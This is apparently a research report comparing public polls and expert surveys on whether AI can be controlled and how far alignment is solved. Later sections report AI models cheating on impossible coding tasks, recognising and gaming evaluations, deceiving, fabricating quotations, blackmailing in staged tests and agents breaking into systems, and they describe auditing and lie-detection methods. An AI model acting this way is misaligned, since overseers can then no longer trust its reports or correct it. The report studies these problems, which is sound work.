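The average answer on the extinction item was slightly below the midpoint of 4, although its wording was stronger than that of the others ("likely to cause" rather than "may be"). Answers also varied widely, with many people firmly agreeing or firmly disagreeing. On the other three items, people expected more harm the further away the victims were. They probably did not see AI as a distant problem, though, because their median guess for the arrival of superintelligence was five years, excluding those who thought it would never happen. (The survey did not define "superintelligence", and the median for "artificial general intelligence" was two years.) People who gave these answers thought there was very little time to find ways to control AI, whether or not they had considered what those ways might be.

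People can reject talk of extinction without being confident that humans will control AI. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Few of those who disagreed said it was because humans would keep AI under control. More said that other problems deserved priority, or that they didn't believe in the extinction scenario.

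This finding limits what anyone can conclude from public optimism. Most of the people who told Rethink Priorities why they weren't worried about extinction didn't cite trust in engineers, so a campaigner who argued that engineers can't control AI would not be addressing the reasons they gave. These explanations are limited evidence, though, because people write the first thing that comes to mind. Someone who listed climate change as more urgent might also have agreed that AI is controllable if asked.

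### Worry in the autumn of 2026

Three polls of American adults in the autumn of 2026 followed a run of news about AI agents breaking into other systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) appeared first, then the Quinnipiac poll, then a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported.

| Poll and date of publication | Subject of the question | Answers |
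|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September 18 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry about it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 30 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 30 | Which is more concerning, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it | 52% humans, 33% agents, 2% neither, 12% no opinion |
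| AP-NORC in Fortune, October 8 | How important it is for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 8 in 10 extremely or very important |

Most Americans in the CBS poll worry about AI acting on its own, while only 33% in the Quinnipiac poll chose that worry. The results are compatible because Quinnipiac made people pick the larger of two worries, so the 52% who chose human misuse include anyone who feared both but feared misuse slightly more. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the 33% as the share of people who fear autonomous AI at all.

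The distinction between misuse and autonomy is also less clear than the question makes it seem. A developer who can reliably direct a model can make it refuse to help a terrorist, so some misuse by outsiders is also a failure of control. But when the developer or a government misuses the model, control may be working perfectly. Respondents who chose "humans" could have had either kind of misuse in mind.

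The AP-NORC item is the one most likely to appear in a headline about control, but it measures priorities and reveals almost nothing about whether people think control is possible. Someone could consider it extremely important that AI stays under human control because they think control is easy and neglecting it would be foolish, or because they think humans are losing it. About as many respondents wanted the government to prioritize protecting the country's workforce. In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues similarly found no clear relation between people's agreement that AI systems should be subservient to humans and how much risk they saw in those systems. Wanting control seems to be fairly separate from expecting to lose it.

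Some people quoted in the AP story seem to want AI controlled but don't expect to have any say in it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver worried mainly about his job, brought up the film *The Terminator* and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His remark is an example of low perceived efficacy, though one person is not a representative sample.

Most of the apparent rise in worry between the 2023 survey and the AP-NORC poll can be explained by how they handled undecided people. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said that AI is developing too fast, against 49% in 2023. But the earlier survey let people answer "not sure", and 19% did, while the AP-NORC answers (64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow) leave almost no room for the undecided. Excluding the undecided from the 2023 figures raises "too fast" to 60% and reduces the increase from 15 points to about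 four. The two polls also used different samples and slightly different wording, so even the remaining four points may not be real.

Other comparisons over time give conflicting results. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm, which had hardly changed since March even though the Hugging Face breach happened between the two polls. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, reports rising concern. Both could be right, because an AI agent that hacks a software company may convince people that the risks are serious without changing what they expect from the chatbot on their phone.

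The groups most worried about AI have clearly changed. According to Rutgers, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the overall figure had barely changed, at 46%. In the September YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The age pattern may have reversed as well. In the 2023 data, older people were somewhat more in favor of slowing AI down, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

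Party loyalty explains the changes in these views better than evidence about the technology does. President Trump opposes slowing AI development, and his supporters have become more comfortable with AI while his opponents have become less so. If people formed their views mainly from evidence about the technology, Democrats and Republicans should have moved in the same direction, because both were exposed to the same models. Survey answers about whether AI will behave safely therefore partly reflect politics, and they could flip again under a different president without any change in alignment research.

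### What people think happens inside a chatbot

The forum essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* claims that people are calmer than they should be because they assume somebody understands the software. None of these polls tests that claim. When the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people in 2025 what a tool such as ChatGPT does when they ask it a question, 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.

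About two-thirds of respondents chose a description in which the answer already exists before anyone asks for it. If AI worked this way, there would be no serious alignment problem, because someone could find and delete a dangerous answer in a database, and a script can't develop aims that its author didn't give it. The responses are good evidence for the essay's account of how people believe AI works.

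The answers have some basis in how chatbots work. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, and developers write standing instructions for them. A person who has seen a chatbot list its web sources could reasonably choose "database" from a short list of options.

It is harder to show that the belief keeps people calm. In the same year, 63% of Americans in the Yahoo/YouGov poll expected loss of control. Since a majority held each view, some people must hold both, unless the two samples differed greatly. There are at least three possible explanations. These people may think of ChatGPT as a lookup tool but imagine future AI as something very different, probably with a body. They may expect AI to obey its owners perfectly but expect the owners to use it recklessly. Or they may have no settled view and choose whichever poll answer sounds sensible.

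Other answers from 2023 point towards the third explanation. Only 53% of respondents said that ChatGPT is not sentient, while 10% said it is and 37% weren't sure. Very few people would be unsure about a database. Bullock and colleagues also report that people trusted "large language models" slightly more than "chatbots" (3.99 against 3.75 out of 7), although the most talked-about chatbot that year was a large language model. Rutgers found in August 2026 that people know less about AI than they think they do. Pauketat and colleagues expected some people to claim they had heard of everything, so they put three made-up names, such as "Talos Systems", into a list of AI companies and products.

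The same survey hints at how people connect intelligence with safety. Respondents rated to what extent the language models of 2023 had each of 14 capacities, and the researchers used factor analysis to group those whose ratings rose and fell together. "Maintaining human-safe goals" fell into a group with being rational, being friendly and thinking analytically. "Seeking power", "having their own motivations" and "deciding their own goals" formed a separate group.

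People who considered the models rational also tended to think their goals were safe. If they extend this to future systems, they will expect smarter AI to be safer. Many safety researchers would say that a system with slightly wrong goals is more dangerous when it is more capable. However, the data describe people's views of early chatbots, and nobody asked these respondents to compare a weak model with a strong one.

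There is only weak evidence that science fiction causes public fear of AI, though popular explanations usually blame it, with the film Theusch mentioned as the standard example. In the 2023 survey, people who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" saw a little more risk, but agreement was more strongly linked to trusting AI and feeling positive about it. Science-fiction fans were also friendlier to AI than other people were, so they don't seem to be the most frightened. Films may still give people a vocabulary for talking about loss of control.

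### Whether anyone can control AI today

No published poll seems to cover whether the public thinks developers can reliably control the AI systems that exist now. The American polls address this only indirectly. CBS asked about worry, Quinnipiac about threats from future systems and AP-NORC about what the government should prioritise. The British polls cited by campaigners concern a ban on superintelligence and an independent regulator. A respondent could answer any of these questions without having a view on whether current methods of control work.

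The 2023 question about creators implies that at least 27% of Americans thought creators could control the AI of the time, assuming respondents took the question literally. Anyone who trusts an AI's creators to control "all current and future versions" must think they can control the current ones. The question sets no upper limit, because everyone who answered "no" or "not sure" might have been thinking only of future versions. The Searchlight result suggests that many of them would have thought a chatbot of the day was perfectly controllable, like a search engine.

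That lower limit is also three years old. In 2023 the typical AI system was a chatbot, and losing control of it meant that it insulted someone or made up a legal case. By late 2026 people had read about agents that broke into another company's computers during a test. Some of the 27% have presumably changed their minds, but no one has surveyed them again.

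## What experts believe about how far the problem is solved

No published survey seems to cover whether AI researchers think methods for reliable control already exist. Existing surveys cover related questions, such as how hard alignment is, whether research on it is on track, and how likely a catastrophe is. Most AI researchers call the problem hard, and most safety researchers doubt that their field is on track to solve it. Since late 2025 a few well-known researchers have become more hopeful, largely because fairly ordinary training methods worked better on recent models than they had expected.

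### Hard, important and no more pressing than other work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 wave. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people answered between 5 and 24 October, a response rate of 15%.

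One set of questions comes close to the subject of alignment. It began with Stuart Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents who saw these questions, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and about 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who chose "much harder". But they didn't generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other AI problems.

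That combination has at least two possible explanations. Respondents may have thought there was plenty of time, since their combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task until 2047. Or they may have doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem yet. The survey didn't include a question to distinguish these explanations. "Harder" is also only a comparison, so a researcher who expects every open problem in AI to be solved within ten years could still say that this one will take longest.

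Support for safety research in general was much stronger. In 2023, 70% of respondents said society should give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But the question defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, so someone who wanted better detection of fake videos could support it without having a view on alignment.

Two other questions bear more directly on control. The first asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% thought this unlikely while 20% thought it likely. The second asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or something about as bad, and 51% put it at 10% or more. A separate random group was asked the same question about AI in general, with no mention of control, and 47% of them put it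 at 10% or more. Failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the first figure should be lower than the second, but the four-point difference is small enough to be chance. Perhaps these researchers were thinking almost entirely of loss of control, or perhaps they gave both versions the same rough answer.

In the same survey, 55% of those asked also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

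Critics have suspected that researchers who fear AI were more eager to take part in the survey. Grace (2025), replying to such criticism in *FAQ*, notes that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk of an extinction-level outcome as everyone else, 5%. This is a good defence of the extinction figure but a weaker one of the answers on alignment, for which Grace reports no similar check.

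These answers are three years old and predate the spread of AI agents. The group ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that results were "coming soon", but none had appeared on the AI Impacts blog as of May 2026.

Vael Gates's 97 interviews from February and March 2022 are older still, but they help show why an expert would reject the alignment problem, which percentages like these can't. Gates chose 92 of the interviewees from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. The interviewees were fairly evenly split on the argument that a very intelligent AI would be dangerous because it wouldn't pursue exactly the goals its designers intended.

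Some of the doubters expected alignment problems to disappear in the normal course of AI development. Others said that testing would catch faults before release, that nobody needs perfect alignment, or that humans are badly aligned with one another too. Many assumed that companies, governments or society in general had the problem under control. The forum essay on public ignorance attributes much the same assumption to people who know nothing about AI, but here it came from people who build the systems. Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment. Their opinions were also not very settled, since 51% said five or six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

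### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and collected 111 responses, an estimated response rate of 10%. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also took part in. The survey seems to date from the summer of 2024.

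Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
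| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.)

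The statement about turning AIs off is the closest one here to a question about reliable control, and safety researchers rejected it almost unanimously. Every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7, for example), so the column probably covers only seven people. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap on this statement, but seven people, most of them apparently from one fellowship, can't represent a profession.

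Field describes two outlooks. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people exaggerate the risks, and an off switch will be enough. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will tend to protect themselves, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. These beliefs correlated with how soon people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who would never build it rated it 1.8.

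These beliefs are correlated, but the data don't establish that each expert belongs to one camp or the other. Field counted two answers as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Some experts also hold views from both camps. In the table, 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 35% think people can always turn AIs off, so at least 12% must think both.

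Field also found that many of these experts didn't know the safety literature. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running and gain resources. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the causation could just as well run the other way, because someone who trusts the off switch has little reason to read about oversight. Field also tried to shift opinions with a short reading, but it had no clear effect, which doesn't support the first explanation.

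O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey in March 2026 but ran it from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Grace criticises the survey for the lower figure. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future.

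Their published results don't show whether respondents thought AI was controllable. The closest evidence is an open question about respondents' biggest worry, in which "alignment and control" accounted for 4.0% of answers and the "black box" nature of models for 3.8%. A broader count that also includes existential risk, advanced AI, missing human oversight, unspecified safety fears, experts' own poor understanding and human disempowerment comes to 19% at most, since one answer could fall into several categories.

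Worry about control depended heavily on whether people expected AGI. About 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. In the Gates interviews, people who accepted the alignment argument usually believed that AGI would arrive. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI at all. Much of the lack of worry in these surveys therefore reflects forecasts about capabilities. A researcher who was relaxed in 2024 because AGI seemed remote hasn't said whether anyone could control it, and might be more worried now.

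### What safety researchers think of their own field

In the spring of 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop put the most direct question on record to about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) reports that most did not agree with the statement "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment". They also doubted that existing projects covered the range of plausible approaches. In this report's terms, they doubted that the problem was solvable in time on the current course, but their answers leave open whether a different course would do better.

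Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone by posting on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a constant topic, so the survey has no response rate. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had spent less than two years in the field, although 18% helped to lead an alignment organisation. The three researchers work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, and they took the result as a reason to pursue more such approaches. They may be right, but the same answers could also be a case for slowing AI down, which roughly two-thirds of respondents seemed to support.

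Respondents were most enthusiastic about testing models for dangerous behaviour and about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They were noticeably less enthusiastic about using AI to solve alignment, the approach Jan Leike has since recommended. They answered in early 2024, when models were much worse research assistants, so they might answer differently today.

A smaller and more senior group answered a survey in February 2026, before an invitation-only summit on existential risk. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others weren't sure that disempowerment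 would be bad if AI systems kept human values alive. The 25% is therefore not the group's estimate of the chance that alignment fails.

When attendees were asked to choose up to three fields that deserved significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked highest. Attendees leaned very slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032, while 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. Some may think alignment is going well, but others could consider it desperately hard and still want extra money to go elsewhere because they think alignment already gets the larger share.

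Attendees disagreed about this in the essays they wrote for the summit. Some thought that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be fatal in more capable ones. They also disagreed about whether handing alignment research to AI is a strategy or just a hope. One critic objected that the guest list represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and that the organisers had recommended essays about human takeover before polling people on it. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which essays got attention, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the essays.

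In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to vote on statements such as "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining" (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, 2026). (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Readers of any background could take part, so this was not an expert survey. The comments are useful mainly because they show how differently people understand the words. One reader expected no current approach to work, so the stage of training didn't matter. Another thought of control as a stopgap that was safer and easier than alignment but less reliable, and that might provide a few extra years, while a third called work on control a waste of time.

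CaML, the research group behind the polls, put a second set of questions to a panel of 15 people whom it describes as alignment researchers, including the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. It has promised a report comparing the panel with forum readers. One invited reader said he couldn't answer because his replies might range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms. Comparisons between expert and public surveys probably call for some caution for the same reason.

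### Why some researchers became more hopeful

None of these surveys polled safety researchers on the same question about alignment progress both before and after 2025. The evidence that opinion has shifted comes from individuals who publicly explained their views, and their reasons are more informative than the survey percentages.

One reason is that language models turned out to know a great deal about human values. Transformer recounts that in 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether anyone could get AI to understand such values. The leading method at the time was trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about what people care about. A language model starts by learning to predict human writing, in which people constantly praise, blame, explain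 and apologise. Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that such a model "understands human values fairly innately now". Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models depend on this understanding, since a system can't follow an instruction to be helpful or harmless if it can't interpret the words.

A reader of Garriga-Alonso's work pointed out that a model can understand values without acting on them. Later training has to make a model that can describe a decent person behave like one. But an older fear, that predicting text might by itself produce a system with hidden aims, has shrunk. Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he has lowered his estimate for this danger from 5–10% to 1–5%. He adds that he never expected most of the difficulty to lie there, so the change doesn't make him an optimist overall.

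Developers have also had many chances to correct their mistakes. For much of the 2010s, many researchers thought they might have to align a powerful system correctly on the first attempt. Garriga-Alonso now thinks that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed their predecessors without sudden leaps. Safety researchers also deliberately build models with a known flaw, called "model organisms", to test whether a proposed remedy works.

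Garriga-Alonso's position is more conditional than his departure from the field suggests. In a reply to Hubinger he told Anthropic's safety staff to keep going, and said that if everyone quit, "we'd be in terrible shape". Everyone else, in his view, would do better to work on something else. (In 2022, some of the researchers whom Gates interviewed had predicted that normal development would take care of alignment. Garriga-Alonso has reached a similar conclusion after watching several generations of models.)

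The argument for gradual correction depends on every failure being small enough to survive and visible enough to notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky still doubts that there will be time for many attempts before AGI. Leike shares the optimism about this approach, but he also expects AI to speed up AI research. If it does, the gaps between successive models could widen just when they need to stay small.

A third reason is that alignment scores improved. The best measure, according to Leike, is automated auditing, which uses three models:

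- An auditing model receives a scenario, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to lure the model under test into behaving badly.
- The model under test responds as it would to a user.
- A judge model reads the whole exchange and grades the behaviour.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic's models improved a lot on this measure between May and November 2025, and that OpenAI's and Google's improved at around the same time. A model that recognises an audit might behave well only while the audit lasts. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, the November model, by finding and removing a set of training data that had made it much more likely to notice tests. The resulting model noticed tests less often but behaved better, whereas one would expect it to behave worse if its good behaviour had depended on noticing them. Leike still describes auditing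 as "very imperfect" and says he can't vouch for other companies' models on this point.

Garriga-Alonso's essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* gives another example. Two researchers, Cundy and Gleave, trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when it was lying. They used the probes to set the reward in further training, and the share of lies fell from 25% to 5%. The probes kept working even though the researchers left them unchanged throughout, when one would expect a model under this pressure to learn to fool them. "Surely it can't be this easy?!" Garriga-Alonso wrote. The remaining 5% would be a lot in a system that answers millions of people, but the experiment shows that training a model against a probe doesn't inevitably teach it to fool the probe.

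Finally, AI has become useful for safety work itself. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all the code for Leike's research and reading most of the test transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would rather lose 10–25% of their staff than their AI tools. David Dalrymple, whose estimate of extinction risk fell sharply in January 2026, found current models more aligned than he had expected and is particularly hopeful about using trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods of this kind had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

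All this evidence comes from a small number of people, and the most detailed figures come from a company's evaluations of its own models. Those who changed their minds also did so before the Hugging Face breach in summer 2026.

### What still goes wrong

Leike considered Claude Opus 4.5 Anthropic's most aligned model in late 2025. But when Anthropic gave it programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it cheated 35% of the time, even though the instructions told it to say so if a task was infeasible. This is compatible with Leike's claim that agentic misalignment had gone to essentially zero, because he was referring to behaviour like blackmail in staged emergencies. Experts who knew all these numbers could still easily disagree about whether the model was "pretty well aligned".

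Readers of Garriga-Alonso's essay had much the same disagreement about their own experience. One said that models lied to him every day. He had asked a chatbot for quotations from a long document, and it made them up, then made up more when he insisted on real ones. Others considered this an error, like a person misremembering, rather than a lie. The distinction affects how worried one should be. Better models should fabricate less if the cause is just a lack of skill, but their fabrications may be harder to spot if training has rewarded answers for looking right.

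Researchers who met in San Diego in December 2025 did not regard the problem as solved. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that more than 300 of them discussed evidence of deception, potential sabotage and the gaming of evaluations in leading models. It says defences lag behind capabilities but finds promise in targeted technical work. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, whose lie-detection result had so impressed Garriga-Alonso, warned in his opening remarks that "We're only as safe as the least safe model", since a safety technique does not protect against models whose developers don't use it.

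The largest gap in the case for optimism is that nobody has tested these methods on systems well beyond human ability. Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt, who disagree about much else, agree on this. Greenblatt expects that with very superhuman models "lots of stuff starts breaking down". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a reason to expect trouble once systems become more powerful than their overseers. Such systems have many more actions open to them, including ways of hiding what they do, so good behaviour from weaker systems is limited evidence of how more powerful ones will behave. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

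### The problems experts call unsolved

The table lists the technical problems that come up most often in these surveys and essays, with a source that raises each one.

| Problem | Why it is hard | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI that outperforms people | People can't reliably reward good work if they can't tell it from bad work | *Alignment is not solved* |
| Training on tasks with no clear right answer | Nobody has an answer key for research judgment or wise advice | *Alignment is not solved* |
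| Specifying what people want | A system may satisfy the wording of a goal and miss its purpose | Grace and colleagues |
| Knowing why a model did something | Its stated reasons may differ from the process that produced the answer | Grace and colleagues |
| Testing models that can recognise tests | Good results may not carry over to ordinary use | *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* |
| Keeping AI willing to be switched off | Staying switched on helps with almost any goal | Field |
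| Keeping values stable while a model goes on learning | New experience could gradually change what training put in | Brazilek and colleagues |
| Preventing deliberate misalignment | Training that can make a model better behaved can also make it malicious | *Alignment is not solved* |

Solving most of the other problems depends on solving supervision. If people could always judge a model's work correctly, they could notice when it had misread a goal or drifted from its values, and correct it. Leike compares improving a superhuman model to raising its score on a test that "you can't look at and don't fully trust".

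He does think that researchers can measure progress on supervision, using a quantity called PGR, for "performance gap recovered". In a typical experiment a weak model plays the part of the human supervisor. It labels a set of questions, making some mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They then calculate

PGR = (strong model's score after training on the weak labels − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score after training on correct labels − weak model's score).

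Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 81% after training on the weak model's labels, and the strong model would have scored 90% with correct labels. The strong model has gained 21 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.7. A PGR of 1 would mean that the weak model's mistakes did not lower the strong model's score.

Calculating the 90% figure, however, requires the correct labels. Researchers have these for exam questions, but they won't have them when the strong model is proposing a way to align its successor and no human can check the answer. Leike's suggestions for such cases include writing detailed marking criteria and refining them whenever a model finds a loophole, or asking models to replicate an important result many times. A commenter on his essay doubted that this would be enough, because every stage of research involves judgments that have no answer key, even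 what to plot on a graph and which odd result to mention, and there are too many to check.

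## Whether the public is more or less confident than experts

AI researchers expect much more good from AI than the public does, but this doesn't show which group is more confident that people can control it. Only one survey here asked both groups about losing control, and the public was more pessimistic. Comparing separate surveys can give either answer, depending on the questions and on who counts as an expert.

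### Optimism about AI's effects

The best-known paired survey on AI comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 5,410 American adults surveyed in August 2024 and 1,013 experts surveyed between August and October of that year. The adults belong to a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The experts had written papers for or presented at one or more of 21 AI conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics.

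| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| I am more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |

The public and experts hardly differed on regulation. Pew researcher Giancarlo Pasquini says in *What Do You Think About AI?* (Communications of the ACM) that 58% of the public and 56% of experts worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. Most of both groups also had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (59% and 55%).

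These answers don't show whether people think AI safety is technically solvable. An expert may expect better medicines from AI systems that are too weak to escape human control, or see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still think AI's effect will probably be positive. A member of the public may expect AI to obey its owners perfectly and still put millions of people out of work. Pew also found that 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, but this has little to do with whether engineers can stop a misbehaving system.

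*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. In both groups, people who saw more benefit in AI generally saw less risk. Perceived benefit accounted for about 41% of the variation in perceived risk among the public (r = −0.64) but only 9% among the academics (r = −0.30). The academics also gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks in their overall verdict on AI, while the public gave them about twice as much. An academic who speaks well of AI may therefore still be quite worried about it.

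### A question about losing control

Brauner and colleagues showed each person a random 15 of 71 statements about the future of AI and asked how likely each was to come true within ten years. The public rated "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" and "AI will destroy humanity" as more likely than the academics did. But the academics rated most statements as more likely than the public did. Their average rating across all the statements was 25 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 13 for the public, so they didn't reject loss of control merely because they doubted that AI would change much.

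In this comparison, the most direct one available, the public is less confident than the academics, but the result is uncertain. If each person saw 15 of 71 statements, only about 25 academics (119 × 15/71) and 230 members of the public rated this one. If their answers varied as much as those for the other statements, the academics' average has a margin of error of about ±26 points. Brauner and colleagues also singled out this statement because the gap was large, and the largest of 71 noisy gaps will usually overstate the real difference.

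The public's averages for the 71 statements were closer together than the academics' were. Brauner and colleagues read this as a sign that experts have a more nuanced view. But some of the academics' wider spread must be noise from such small groups, and people who are unsure of a subject often choose answers near the middle of a scale. If the academics rated loss of control near the bottom and much of the public chose the middle, the public would look alarmed even though many people were only guessing.

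Many of the academics were not specialists either, since 62 of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as basic or "well-informed" rather than expert. The ten-year limit is another problem, because an academic who thinks powerful AI is decades away would call the statement unlikely without being confident that anyone could control such AI.

### A comparison worked through

Setting two separate surveys side by side gives the opposite result. For the public, the best available item is the 2023 statement "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, put agreement at 57.2%, which leaves out everyone who had no opinion. About 975 of the 1,099 respondents appear to have had one. With the others back in the base, agreement is

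57.2% × 975 ÷ 1,099 ≈ 51%.

Another 38% had an opinion but didn't agree, and 11% had no opinion. The margin of error is about three points, so roughly half the public agreed, but not a clear majority.

Some of that half probably agreed out of habit. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, a post about the same data, reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows down AI development, while 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with both. If habit added four points to agreement with each of these statements and with the one about control, a rough correction would lower agreement with the control statement to about 53% of people with an opinion and to less than half (47%) of all respondents.

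The most comparable statement put to experts, in Severin Field's survey, was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed. On the uncorrected figures, the public is 16 points more confident than the experts.

The size of that gap depends heavily on which experts are compared with the public. Safety researchers gave the statement an average of 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, academics 2.93 and industry staff 2.71. Field counted ratings of 4 and 5 as agreement. Anyone who agreed therefore scored at least 3 points above the minimum, so an average of 1.29 means that at most about 10% of safety researchers agreed (0.29 ÷ 3). They made up roughly a tenth of the sample, so around 38% of the other experts must have agreed for the total to reach 35%.

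Changing the question put to the public can reverse which group appears more confident. In the same 2023 survey, only 27% of respondents trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. The table shows each of the two percentages for the public minus the percentage of experts who agreed, so a positive number means the public is more confident.

| Experts in Field's survey | Agree that we can always turn AIs off | Gap from the 51% who think humanity will control AI | Gap from the 27% who trust an AI's creators |
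|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | At most 10% | At least +41 points | At least +17 points |
| All experts | 35% | +16 points | −8 points |
| All except safety researchers | About 38% | +13 points | −11 points |

In the last column, the sign depends on which experts the public is compared with. The public looks more confident than safety researchers but less confident than academics and industry staff. With only about a hundred experts, the margin of error is around ten points, so the −8 could easily be chance and the −11 is borderline. The gap with safety researchers is very large but is probably based on only seven people.

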